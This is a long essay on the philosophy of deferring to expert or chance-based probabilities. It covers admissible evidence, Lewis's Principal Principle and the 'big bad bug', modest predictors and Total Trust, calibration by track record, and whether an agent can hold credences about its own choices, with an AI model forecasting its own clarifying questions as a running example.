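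The difference between the forecasts shrinks as the batch grows. If the predictor forecasts that exactly 300 of 1,000 runs will contain a question, and two of the first four do, the credence for the fifth is 298/996, or 0.299. Someone forecasting a single conversation with a widely used system can usually ignore the difference. The difference becomes large again near the end of the batch, when only a few runs remain to make up the total.

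### When two admissible facts are inadmissible together

An agent cannot reliably filter its evidence by checking one item at a time and discarding whatever is inadmissible, because a simple scrambling scheme can make this method fail.

After the task, an engineer writes down 1 if the output contained a question and 0 if it did not. She then tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, changes the digit to the other one. (Computer scientists know this operation as exclusive-or.) With a forecast of 0.30 for a question, the possibilities are:

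| | Heads: digit changed | Tails: digit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.15, digit reads 0 | 0.15, digit reads 1 |
| No question | 0.35, digit reads 1 | 0.35, digit reads 0 |

Suppose the model learns that the digit reads 1. Either there was a question and the coin landed tails, or there was no question and the coin landed heads. The model's credence that there was a question is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.30, the same as before. It is also 0.30 if the model learns only how the coin landed. Each fact is admissible by itself, but if the model learns both that the digit reads 1 and that the coin landed tails, it knows that there was a question.

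Pieces of evidence that are inadmissible separately can also be admissible together. For example, two logs that are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, are both inadmissible on their own. If one records a question and the other does not, their effects cancel and the credence returns to 0.30.

Lewis held that any combination of admissible propositions is admissible, because propositions that are not about how the chance processes turned out cannot be combined into one that is. This reasoning is sound for his two kinds of admissible information. It does not cover the scrambled digit, which is partly about the outcome even though it leaves the credence unchanged. An agent that uses the screening-off definition therefore has to apply it to all its evidence at once.

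### Letting the predictor take account of everything

The proviso tells an agent when it may defer, but gives it no advice when its evidence is inadmissible. In the work that distinguished better-informed experts from better judges of evidence, Ned Hall proposed to treat chance as a judge of evidence. Briggs writes the resulting rule as

Cr(A | P(A | E) = x and E) = x

where E is everything the agent knows. The agent no longer asks for the chance of A. It asks for the chance of A given all its evidence, and adopts that. Elga's rule for a guru does the same thing for human advisers. (Huw Price later extended Hall's proposal from chance to causation.)

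Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, shows how to get such a rule from Lewis's restricted principle in a few steps. Let f be the function that gives the chances, let E be the total evidence, and let E* be its admissible part. Lewis's principle covers a person who knows only f and E*. She should give a credence of f(A and E) to "A and E" and a credence of f(E) to E. If she then learns the rest of E, she conditions on it:

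Cr(A | f gives the chances, and E) = f(A and E) / f(E) = f(A | E)

The admissible part has dropped out, so we don't need to specify it exactly. The derivation also gives a test for admissibility. E is admissible for A when f(A | E) = f(A), which means E would not change the predictor's probability for A.

This rule covers all the earlier cases. If the predictor's data already include the model's ten runs, conditioning on them again doesn't change its probability. If the predictor has only ten runs of its own, conditioning on the model's runs raises its probability from 0.333 to 0.50, and the model should adopt the new value. Conditioning on the leaked log gives a probability of 0.89. Conditioning on either the scrambled digit or the coin alone leaves the probability at 0.30, but conditioning on both moves it to 0 or 1.

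To use its own evidence while deferring, the agent needs more from the predictor than one number. It needs the predictor's probability for A given that evidence, E. If the predictor assigns E a probability of zero, this conditional probability is undefined under the usual definition, and the agent gets no guidance. The agent must also rely on the predictor to interpret E correctly. If the agent has information that one of its logs is corrupt, it should include that information in E, because a predictor that treated the log as accurate would give the wrong answer.

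The rule may be needed less for chance than Lewis's seers and time travellers suggest. Schwarz asks how an oracle could change someone's credence in heads while the chance of heads stayed at 1/2. If the laws of nature guarantee that the oracle is correct, the chance of heads is 1 once it has predicted heads. If the laws only make it very probable that the oracle is correct, the chance is above 1/2. In both cases, the prediction is evidence about the chance, so it is admissible. If no law connects the oracle to the coin and its record is pure luck, a person who knows this should ignore its prediction.

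A reader of Schwarz's article objected that Lewis could stipulate an oracle that is always right by luck, so that people who believed it would have more true beliefs about the future. Schwarz replied that whether they should follow the oracle depends on what they believe about their world. If they think it has merely been lucky, he said, following it over the known chances would be unreasonable, though he admitted that this is hard to argue for.

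The argument works because chances change as history unfolds. Once an oracle has spoken or a coin has landed, the present chances already reflect it. But an outside predictor's probabilities change only when the predictor learns something. If a model remembers ten runs that the predictor has not seen, that evidence is inadmissible, even though it is ordinary evidence from the past and not information from the future.

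### Chances that undermine themselves

Lewis's principle ran into a different difficulty when he combined it with Humean Supervenience, a view he named after David Hume. He wanted to show that chances consist only in the pattern of particular events in the world's whole history, past and future. In the simplest version of this view, the chance of an event is how often events of that kind occur overall.

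Suppose a world's entire history contains only ten runs, three of which contain a question. On the simple version, each run had a 0.3 chance of containing one. If the runs are treated as independent, the chance at the start that all ten would contain a question was 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. By the Principal Principle, someone who knew the chances should have given that possibility the same credence. But if all ten runs had contained a question, each run's chance would have been 1. Someone who knew that the chance was 0.3 could therefore rule the possibility out, so her credence should have been zero.

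Philosophers call a possible future of this kind an undermining future. It has some chance of happening, but if it happened, the chances would have been different. Lewis's example was tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of about twelve years. There is a tiny chance that far more tritium will exist in the future than has existed so far, and that all of it will decay within minutes. On most Humean accounts, tritium's half-life would then have been much shorter than it is. Lewis called the problem the "big bad bug".

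The contradiction can be traced to admissibility. On a Humean view, a fact about chance is partly a fact about the future, so the chance itself is inadmissible evidence. *Understanding Admissibility* (2023) observes that Lewis's reformulation of his Principal Principle, which equates chance with reasonable credence given history and the laws, is valid only where that information is admissible. Thau notes that one could escape the contradiction by saying that the principle does not apply. Briggs replies that this makes the principle almost useless, since it would hardly ever apply.

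Carl Hoefer suggested a narrower restriction, under which the principle applies to every proposition too weak to undermine the chances. Briggs refutes this with an example in which the only events left before the universe ends are two coin tosses. Either both coins have a 1/4 chance of heads or both have a 3/4 chance, and two heads would rule out the 1/4 theory. If the 1/4 theory is true, the chance of getting either two heads or two tails is 5/8. The statement that one of these results will happen rules out neither theory, so Hoefer's version applies to it and requires a credence of 5/8. Two heads is impossible on the 1/4 theory, so all of that credence must go to two tails. The chance that the first coin lands tails is 3/4, which leaves 1/8 for tails then heads. The chance of exactly one head is 3/8, which leaves 1/4 for heads then tails. The credence that the second coin lands tails is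 then 5/8 + 1/4 = 7/8, but the principle also requires it to be 3/4.

In 1994, Hall and Lewis independently proposed a replacement, the New Principle, in the same round of debate as Thau's work on admissibility. If H is the complete history so far and T is the complete theory of chance, then

Cr(A | H and T) = P(A | T)

A person's credence in A should match the chance of A given that the theory of chance is true, rather than the unconditional chance of A. In the two-coin case, suppose that the 1/4 theory would be false only if both coins landed heads. Its chances are 9/16 for two tails and 3/16 for each mixed result. Dividing by 15/16 to exclude two heads gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The credence that each coin lands tails is then 0.8, and the contradiction disappears.

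The New Principle also gives the right answer in the world of ten runs. On the simple Humean view, "the chance is 0.3" contains the same information as "exactly three of the ten runs will contain a question". Given that theory and two questions in the first four runs, exactly one of the remaining six runs will contain a question, so the chance of a question on the fifth run is 1/6.

Schwarz explains the New Principle as another case of telling an expert something the expert might not know. An agent who supposes that f gives the chances is making an assumption to which f itself may assign a probability below 1. She should therefore use f's probability conditional on that assumption as well as on her evidence. If f assigns the assumption probability 1, conditioning on it makes no difference.

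The new principle is harder to use and less obviously right. People can sometimes estimate the chance that an atom will decay this year, but few could calculate that chance conditional on a complete theory of chance. In practice they do not have to, because one atom's decay carries almost no information about the pattern of the whole universe. The old principle is therefore an excellent approximation for small events, just as 298/996 is close to 0.3.

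Briggs has a deeper objection to Hall's defence of the New Principle, which compares chance to an adviser who is good at judging evidence. If Humean Supervenience is true, chances are a reliable guide because they depend on future events that nobody can yet see. Chance is then more like a hesitant eyewitness than a good judge of evidence, so a Humean who accepts the New Principle needs another reason to do so.

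Ismael, in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, argues for a different solution, in which a person uses chances without conditioning on the theory that supplies them. She averages the chances given by the competing theories, weighted by her confidence in each. Briggs answers that she also has to update this confidence when results come in. To do so with Bayes' theorem, she needs to know how probable each result is if a theory is true, which Ismael leaves out. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, denies that the Principal Principle must contradict Humean Supervenience. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that Lewis misdiagnosed the problem and never solved it.

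An outside predictor can raise the same problem even if nobody holds a Humean view of chance. Briggs considers a listener who counts an adviser as an expert only if certain important predictions come true. Suppose an adviser gives two independent events a probability of 0.9 each, and the listener will count her as an expert only if at least one of them happens. The adviser gives herself a 0.99 probability of passing this test. Assuming she is an expert, the listener should give each event the probability she gives it conditional on passing, which is 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.909.

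## How far should an agent trust a predictor that may be wrong?

The derivation of deference assumes that a predictor knows what it has learned, and therefore knows its own probabilities. Even a careful forecaster can fail this condition. In an example from *Evidence*, someone looks at pictures of two spoons of similar length. She may be 70% confident that the top one is longer and still be unsure whether the pictures support 70% rather than 60% or 80%. Philosophers call a predictor modest if it is unsure whether its own probabilities are the right ones.

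### A modest predictor

Suppose next week's task will involve code, prose or data. Call these states 1, 2 and 3. The model gives each a credence of 1/3. Whichever state is actual, the predictor gives it a probability of 1/2 and gives the other two 1/4 each:

| Actual state | P(state 1) | P(state 2) | P(state 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

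The model has the information in this table. If it learns that the predictor gives state 1 a probability of 1/2, its credence in state 1 should be 1, because the predictor gives that probability only when state 1 is actual. The deference formula would set this credence at 1/2. If the model instead learns that the predictor gives state 1 a probability of 1/4, its credence in state 1 should be 0.

The predictor is uncertain which row of the table it is in. In state 1, it assigns probability 1/4 to state 2, where its probabilities would be different. If it could condition on its own report and the table, it would become certain too, so the report contains evidence that the predictor has not used.

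A different predictor could give the same probabilities and warrant ordinary deference. Suppose a sensor reports the true state half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, and the predictor conditions on the reading. This predictor also gives one state probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, but the state it favours is the actual one only half the time, so the right credence in that state is 1/2. A single report doesn't show which predictor produced it, so the model also needs information about how the reports relate to the truth.

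*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why no agent can defer to a modest predictor about everything. An agent that learns the predictor's whole set of probabilities, ρ, becomes certain that the predictor's probabilities are ρ. A modest predictor gives that claim a probability below 1, so the agent cannot adopt all of ρ.

### Two weaker principles

Adam Elga proposed a repair in 2013, the New Rational Reflection principle:

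Cr(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)

The agent adopts the probability that the predictor would assign after conditioning on what its own probabilities are. Hall and Lewis made the same repair for chances that undermine themselves. The repair gives the right answer in the three-state case, since a predictor that conditioned on being in the first row would assign probability 1 to state 1.

But New Rational Reflection is too weak to identify a predictor worth following. Dorst and colleagues describe a predictor that always gives the truth a probability of 0.2 and the falsehood 0.8. Suppose it predicts whether the model will ask a question, and the model's own credence is 0.5. If both learned the predictor's probabilities, both would become certain of the truth, so the pair satisfies the principle. Yet if the model let the predictor place a $1 bet for it, the predictor would choose the losing side every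 time, while a coin toss would choose the winning side half the time.

Dorst's own proposal, which he calls Trust, replaces exact reports with thresholds. In its simplest form,

Cr(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

An exact probability can count against A because it rules out higher ones. In the three-state case, a report of exactly 1/4 for state 1 shows that the predictor did not give it 1/2, so state 1 is false. If the model learns only that the probability is at least 1/4, it can't rule out any state, and its credence stays at 1/3, above the threshold. The predictor that always favours the falsehood fails the test, because a probability of at least 0.8 for A shows that A is false.

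The full version of Trust extends this to conditional probabilities: Cr(A | B and P(A | B) ≥ t) ≥ t. Dorst conjectured that an agent satisfies it exactly when the agent would let the predictor make any decision on its behalf. He and his co-authors later found a counterexample by computer:

| Actual state | Agent's credence in this state | Predictor's probabilities for states 1, 2, 3 | Bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|
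| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | $29 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −$3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −$13 |

The predictor's expected payoff from the bet is $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60, depending on the state, so it always accepts. The agent's expected payoff is 0.17 × $29 − 0.56 × $3 − 0.27 × $13 = −$0.26, so it would rather refuse. Trust holds here for every pair of propositions, but a bet with three different payoffs depends on more than whether one proposition is true.

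### Total Trust

Total Trust extends the threshold test from propositions to any quantity X that takes a numerical value in each state, such as a payoff or a number of questions. Write Est(X) for the predictor's estimate of X, meaning its expected value under the predictor's probabilities, and Exp(X) for the agent's. The agent totally trusts the predictor when

Exp(X | Est(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every X and every t. The bet in the counterexample fails this test, because the predictor's estimate is always at least $0.30 and the agent's is −$0.26.

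To check the three-state case, suppose the model would ask 8 questions in state 1, 4 in state 2 and none in state 3. In state 1, the predictor's estimate is 8/2 + 4/4 + 0/4 = 5. The other estimates follow in the same way:

| Actual state | Questions | Predictor's estimate | Model's expectation if it learns the estimate is at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

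The last column is never below the column beside it, and the same holds for any other quantity. Let X have values x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the three states, with average m. The predictor's estimate in state i is xᵢ/4 + 3m/4, which rises with xᵢ, so the states where the estimate is at least t are those where X is highest. Let a be the average of X over those states, which is at least m. The average estimate there is a/4 + 3m/4, which is at most a. Each of those estimates is at least t, so their average is at least t, and therefore a is too.

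A predictor can always give the true state the highest probability and still lead an agent that trusts it to take a losing bet. Suppose only the second row of the original table changes, so that in state 2 the predictor assigns probabilities of 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8 to states 1, 2 and 3. A bet pays $5 in state 1, loses $1 in state 2 and loses $10 in state 3. In state 2, the bet's expected value under the predictor's probabilities is 15/8 − 4/8 − 10/8 = $0.125, so the agent accepts. The agent refuses the bet in states 1 and 3, so it takes the bet only in the state where it loses $1.

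Dorst and colleagues give an exact test for when a predictor deserves Total Trust. In each state the agent considers possible, the predictor's probabilities must be a weighted average of the probabilities it would have if it learned its own and the probabilities it has in other states it leaves open. The agent's credences must also be a weighted average of the predictor's possible probabilities. The original table passes this test. Its first row is the equally weighted average of the other two rows and (1, 0, 0), which the predictor would hold if it learned its own probabilities. The model's credences of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 are the equally weighted average of all three rows. The altered table fails because no such weights exist for its second row.

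### Choices and accuracy

The main theorem in *Deference Done Better* links Total Trust to decisions. Imagine a finite set of options, each with a payoff in every state. The agent can pick one now, or let the predictor's probabilities pick whichever option has the highest expected payoff by their lights. The agent totally trusts the predictor if and only if, for every such set, it expects delegating to pay at least as well as any option it could pick itself. (The theorem assumes finitely many states, and payoffs that measure what the agent wants.)

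One direction has a short proof. Suppose Total Trust fails because the agent expects X to be worth only $3 when the predictor's estimate is at least $5, and the predictor's other possible estimates are all below $4. If the choice is between X and a certain $4, the predictor takes X when its estimate is at least $5 and takes the $4 otherwise. The agent expects X to be worth only $3 in the first case, so it expects to do better by taking the $4 itself than by deferring. The same construction works for any failure of Total Trust.

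The theorem compares delegating with choosing before the report arrives. An agent that can read the report and knows how reports relate to the truth can do better than either. In the three-state case, the model's expected Brier score for state 1 is 0.222 if it keeps its credence of 1/3, 0.125 if it copies the predictor's number, and 0 if it conditions on that number. A modest predictor may therefore be worth following even though copying its number discards information.

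Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the predictor to be at least as accurate as oneself. Dorst and colleagues proved this for estimates of one quantity at a time. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a direct proof for a score that covers all quantities together. The score, which Jason Konek devised, treats each quantity as a gamble. It penalises accepting gambles that lose and refusing ones that would have won, in proportion to the money lost or missed. Versions of the score weight the gambles differently, and the agent totally trusts the predictor exactly when it expects the predictor to score at least as well as itself on every version.

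An agent can expect a predictor to have a better Brier score than its own and still expect to lose on some bets by following it, because a good average score can hide overconfidence. In another case from Dorst and colleagues, the agent's credences in the three states are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In states 1 and 2, the predictor gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and state 2 a probability of 0.1. In state 3, it agrees with the agent. The agent expects the predictor's Brier score to be at least as good as its own on every proposition, and better for state 1 (0.165 against 0.24). But when the predictor gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, the agent expects state 1 to be actual only 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% of the time. If a ticket that pays $100 in state 1 costs $85, following the predictor means buying it whenever that probability is 0.9, and the agent would expect to lose $5 each time.

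### Trust on a single question

Few predictors deserve trust about everything. Trust on one question requires the threshold test only for quantities that the answer to that question determines. For a yes-or-no question such as whether the model will produce A, this comes to two conditions:

Cr(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t and Cr(A | P(A) ≤ t) ≤ t

Benjamin Levinstein showed in 2019 that an agent meets both conditions if and only if it expects the predictor's probability for A to be at least as accurate as its own, on every score in a standard class that includes the Brier score.

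A model can trust a predictor on one question without deferring to it exactly, even if the predictor knows its own probabilities. Let A be the claim that the model will ask a clarifying question. Suppose the predictor will report a probability of 1, 0.6 or 0 for A, and the model gives these reports credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The model thinks the reports of 1 and 0 are always correct, but that A is true only half the time when the report is 0.6. It should therefore adopt a credence of 0.5 after hearing 0.6, which violates the deference formula. The threshold conditions still hold, because the model's credence in A is 2/3 if the report is at least 0.6 and 1/3 if it is at most 0.6. Dorst and colleagues use this structure as an example of a predictor to which an agent would hand over every decision about A. They conjectured that an agent who trusts a predictor on a question would always do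 this for decisions about that question, but they did not prove it in general.

It is natural for an agent to trust a predictor of its behaviour on one matter without trusting it on others. Someone who has counted clarifying questions in 1,000 runs of a model knows how often it asks them, but the count is little evidence of whether the questions help users or what the model would do on a different kind of task. If the model is deciding whether to set aside time for the user's reply, and the payoffs depend only on whether it asks a question, it has reason to use the predictor's probability of 0.30 that it will ask. Whether asking is a good idea depends on many other things, which the model may know more about than the predictor does.

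### Correcting a forecast by its track record

The three-state model knows exactly how reports relate to the truth. In practice, an agent has to learn this from past forecasts. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, gives a rule for using such a record, with a murder witness as the example. The witness is 95% confident that John is the murderer. She then reads research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If she concludes that people as confident as she is are right 70% of the time, she should lower her credence to 0.70. Write n for her present credence and z for the objective probability that A is true when she has that credence. Then

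Cr(A | Cr(A) = n and the reliability of n is z) = z

The rule follows from the Principal Principle, with reliability as the known chance. It raises an underconfident person's credence and lowers an overconfident person's. It also applies to other people's opinions. If Alice is 90% confident of a claim, and half the claims she holds with that confidence are true, a listener with no other information should give the claim a credence of 0.5.

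Suppose the outside predictor has said on 200 earlier occasions that the model would ask a question with probability 0.30, and the model asked one on 80 of them. With no other evidence, the model should treat a report of 0.30 as 0.40. Briggs's correction for expected mistakes has the same effect, and the track record determines the size of the correction. In the three-state case, a long enough record would show that the predicted event always happens after a report of 1/2 and never after a report of 1/4, so the rule would turn those reports into 1 and 0.

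Roush's z is a considered judgement of reliability, and it can differ from the raw frequency. Suppose the model starts with as much confidence in the predictor as it would have after seeing 100 forecasts of 0.30, 30 of which were followed by a question. After 200 new cases, 80 of them with questions, its estimate is (30 + 80) / 300, or about 0.37. With only ten new cases, four of them with questions, the estimate would be 34/110, or about 0.31.

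If a witness applies the rule to herself and is certain that her credence is 0.95 and that its reliability is 0.70, she seems to need credences of both 0.95 and 0.70 at once. Roush replies that people are not perfectly certain of their own credences, and need not be, since what someone believes is an empirical matter.

Two track records can also conflict. Suppose two diners with equally good records split a restaurant bill, and one gets $45 while the other gets $43. If each record implies that its owner's answer is probably right, the implications contradict each other, because at most one answer is correct. Roush concludes that the diners need more information before they can learn anything from the rule. The most useful information for the model would be a record of occasions when the predictor gave 0.30 and the model gave 0.70. The model should not then use its ten remembered runs to shift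 the result towards 0.70, since its own forecast already reflects them.

A reasoner might then ask how reliable the corrected credence is, correct it again, and so on. Roush answers that each correction needs its own evidence. To revise the credence again after moving from 0.30 to 0.40, the model would need a record of cases it had already revised from 0.30 to 0.40. Such records get smaller at each step and soon run out.

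### Choosing when to comply

An agent may also follow a predictor only some of the time. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove a lemma that seems to count against this. If a predictor doesn't give the right probability for every input, there is some rule for when to follow it under which its expected squared error, on the occasions when the agent follows it, is worse than that of a single constant forecast.

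Suppose a predictor correctly gives a 0.10 chance of a clarifying question on coding tasks, but gives 0.30 on writing tasks, where the true rate is 0.50. Someone who follows it only on writing tasks gets an expected Brier score of 0.29 on those tasks. Always saying 0.50 would have scored better, at 0.25. The proof similarly uses a user who follows the predictor only on a set of inputs where it is wrong and the correct probability is the same for every input.

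The lemma shows that a bad rule exists, but a good one may exist too. If the same person follows the predictor on coding tasks and says 0.50 on writing tasks, the average score over equal numbers of each is 0.17, which is better than the 0.19 from following the predictor everywhere. Nor does the lemma imply that a single constant beats the predictor overall, since the constant depends on which occasions the rule selects.

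According to Alur and colleagues, if users may comply in any pattern, only the best possible predictor is safe for all of them, and designers generally can't learn that predictor from limited data. If users follow fairly simple rules, such as ignoring a medical risk score for patients over 65, one predictor can be nearly optimal for every user, though the guarantee is weaker for those who rarely comply.

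The same paper has evidence that selective reliance can help. In a test on 500 chest X-rays, three radiologists were about as accurate overall as eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. All eight algorithms predicted a collapse for 148 patients. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those who did not have a collapsed lung, while still identifying 84.0% of those who did. The radiologist could therefore distinguish between patients for whom the algorithms all made the same prediction.

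These results apply only where the prediction does not influence the outcome. An algorithm's prediction does not change whether a lung has already collapsed, but a prediction that a model will ask a question could affect whether the model asks one.

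## Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

An agent can defer to a forecast of an event only if it can have a credence about that event. Some philosophers argue that an agent should have no credence about its own choice until it has made up its mind. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi later summarized it as "deliberation crowds out prediction." Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. The waiter can have a credence that she will order the red. According to Spohn and Levi, the diner should have no act credence while she is still choosing, which means she should assign no probability to ordering either wine.

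Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the thesis from the weaker and more popular claim that people cannot be certain of a choice while they are making it. Levi allows people to predict their own later choices, just as they predict other people's. The thesis covers only unconditional credences, so the diner may have a credence that she will order red given that the kitchen has run out of fish.

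### Betting on one's own choice

A person's betting rate for an event is the highest price she will pay for a ticket that pays a prize if the event happens, divided by the prize. Many philosophers equate this rate with her credence, which assumes that the bet doesn't affect the event.

Suppose the red wine is worth $10 more to the diner than the white. A friend who has often watched her order thinks there is a 5% chance that she will choose white, and he offers her a ticket that pays $20 if she does. If she buys it for $6 and orders white, she makes $14 on the ticket and gives up $10 of enjoyment, so she is $4 better off than if she had refused the ticket and ordered red. She gains by buying the ticket and ordering white whenever the ticket costs less than $10, so her betting rate for white seems to be 10/20, or 0.5.

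If the ticket pays $40, she should pay up to $30, a betting rate of 0.75. If it pays $10, she should pay nothing. A ticket that pays S dollars is worth S − 10 to her, so her rate is (S − 10)/S, which depends on the size of the prize. Her rate for rain, by contrast, would be the same for any moderate prize. Spohn concluded that a person's readiness to bet on her own act depends only on how much she can gain, so she has neither a betting rate nor a credence for it.

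Rabinowicz notes that this calculation assumes the diner is sure to order white once she has the ticket. If she might order red out of habit, $6 could be too much to pay. He then gives a version that assumes only that the ticket makes white more likely, which means the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that people have no betting rates for the options they are choosing among, but he denies that they therefore have no credences. Hájek agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a bet paid him a million dollars for doing so. The bet's effect does not show that he had no credence before it.

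Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change the diner's incentives. She agrees to trade a $20 ticket on white at a fixed price, without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Buying would give her a reason to order white, and selling would give her a reason not to. If she has no idea which she will have to do, and judges the deal by whichever is worse for her, she will accept only a price at which she would not expect to lose either way. If her credence that she will order white is 0.05, that price is $1. At $3, she would expect to lose $2 as a buyer. Rabinowicz concedes that people are hardly ever so uncertain, and that under Levi's own rule for such cases the diner would refuse the deal.

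The betting argument is stronger for someone who defines credence by choices among bets, as Frank Ramsey did in 1926. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare the options in Ramsey's model to a bank of switches. The way a person sets the switches reveals her credences about the rest of the world. A bet on the position of one switch only adds a reward for setting it that way, so it doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to set it that way. The philosopher James Joyce, who rejected Levi's thesis in 2002, replied that this makes credences about one's own acts "difficult to measure" but not incoherent.

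### Certainty and the loss of an option

Levi's main argument starts with a ticket on the option the person prefers. Suppose the diner can buy a ticket that pays $20 if she orders red. She should accept any price up to $20, because she can then order red and be no worse off than if she had ordered it without the ticket. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1. If this is also her credence, she is certain that she will order red.

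Levi adds that if a person is certain she will not do something, it is no longer an option for her. The diner can then no longer choose white, and the same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, leaving principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that people should have act credences.

Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will change lanes, she should not accelerate. Similarly, a diner with any doubt that she will order red should not pay $20 for a ticket that can at best return her money.

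Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that offering the diner a ticket gives her a new option, buying it and ordering red. She has that option only if she is sure she would carry it out if she chose it. If the wine is not under her control, she may well have doubts, but then she is not deliberating about the wine. This answer rules out doubt about whether she would carry out her choice, but she can still doubt which choice she will make.

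Hájek questions other steps. A person need not be certain she will choose rationally, and her past behaviour may give her good reason to doubt it. Even if she is certain, she may not yet have worked out which option is best. He also thinks "available" has two meanings. A diner who is certain she will order red is still able to order white. Rabinowicz mentions Erik Carlson's related point that the diner may be sure she will not order white only because she is sure she will not consider it.

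Levi's principle about lost options also applies only to certainty, so a credence of 0.30 in white leaves both wines available. The argument reaches certainty only by assuming that credences are betting rates, and it fails if Rabinowicz and Hájek are right to separate the two. Levi replied in 2007 that he had always meant the argument to depend on that assumption. He added that a deliberating agent could coherently have act credences, but that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon".

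### Are act credences useless?

Spohn had similarly argued that a person chooses the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may". When the diner compares the wines, how likely she is to order either of them is irrelevant. Joyce accepts this much, and in passages that Liu and Price quote, he says it is always fallacious to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it.

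Rabinowicz replies that a credence can be useless for a decision without being harmful. If the diner had a credence of 0.05 at noon that she would order white, based on years of ordering red, opening the menu gives her no evidence against it. The credence might even help her, because an unattractive-looking option that she is unlikely to choose may not deserve much thought. Hájek cites Edward Elliott's point that standard decision theory also ignores how much people value events they cannot influence, such as the weather, though people clearly have preferences about them.

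Act credences have a larger role in Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation. A person starts with a credence for each option, calculates what each option is worth, raises her credence in the better ones, and repeats these steps until she settles. The repetition matters when an option's value depends on how likely she is to choose it. Spohn told Rabinowicz that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberation. That reply defends his claim about decision theory, but it does not show that people who deliberate have no act credences.

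Joyce uses an agent's beliefs about its own choice to help explain its action. In his model, making a decision partly consists in coming to believe that one has decided. As red comes to look better, the diner becomes more confident that she will decide on red, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her belief makes itself true, so each increase in her confidence is also evidence for that increase, rather than wishful thinking.

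### Missing credences

Spohn and Levi's thesis leaves gaps in people's credences. The diner's credence in white disappears when she begins to deliberate and returns when she decides, although she has not conditioned on any evidence that would remove it. Credences about other people can disappear too. In one of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would also be a credence that he will choose Iraq, so under the thesis he can have neither. In another case, someone studies an agent's situation, predicts what the agent will choose, and then discovers that he is the agent. It seems odd that this discovery should remove his credence.

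Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are ordinary. They imagine that Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it when she finds new evidence at lunch. While she thinks it over that afternoon, her old credence is out of date and she does not have a new one yet, much as an airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. Liu and Price do not object to saying that her credence is still 75% until she replaces it, as long as everyone understands that she no longer uses that number as a guide.

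Unlike Marple, a diner who opens a menu may have no new evidence. To explain the difference, Liu and Price turn to what Richard Moran, following Roy Edgley, calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to order, you think about the food. You learn what you will do by deciding, and while you are deciding, you set aside what your past behaviour suggests you will do.

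In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. If she instead asks whether he expects to order toast today, she is only repeating the first question. An assistant on his phone could still forecast his order while he makes up his mind. If the guest and his phone count as one agent, that agent has an act credence, meaning a credence about a choice it is still making. Liu and Price would not count them as one agent, because the phone is not responsible for what he orders.

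Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce speaks of a self-fulfilling belief where Ramsey and Levi would speak of an intention. Joyce also holds that a person who is deliberating need not match her beliefs about her own act to her earlier evidence, a principle he calls evidential autonomy. Liu and Price think this principle is what was right in Levi's thesis.

This diagnosis fits Joyce better than Hájek. Hájek says that a person's past choices in similar situations, and the choices of similar people, are evidence about what she will choose, so he is not relabelling intentions. He thinks that she has this evidence and more when she deliberates, because she can also notice her own inclinations. There is a real disagreement about whether such evidence should affect her credence while she is choosing, and it matters for deference.

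### Planning around one's own failure

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, criticises Hájek for relying on choices that are easy to carry out, such as which wine to drink, and borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking about running a marathon, which would take months of training, and she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to succeed. Yet people who marry or give up smoking usually have to make resolutions against the odds.

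Vavova compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery, where the chance of getting in is also 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on the runner in both cases. But the runner can decide to keep training, whereas she cannot decide to win a lottery. If she treats her training as another lottery, she makes a factual mistake and may bring about the failure she predicts. Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but does not rule it out. The runner still needs the statistics, just as a smoker needs to know how hard it is to quit, or he may try without the help he needs.

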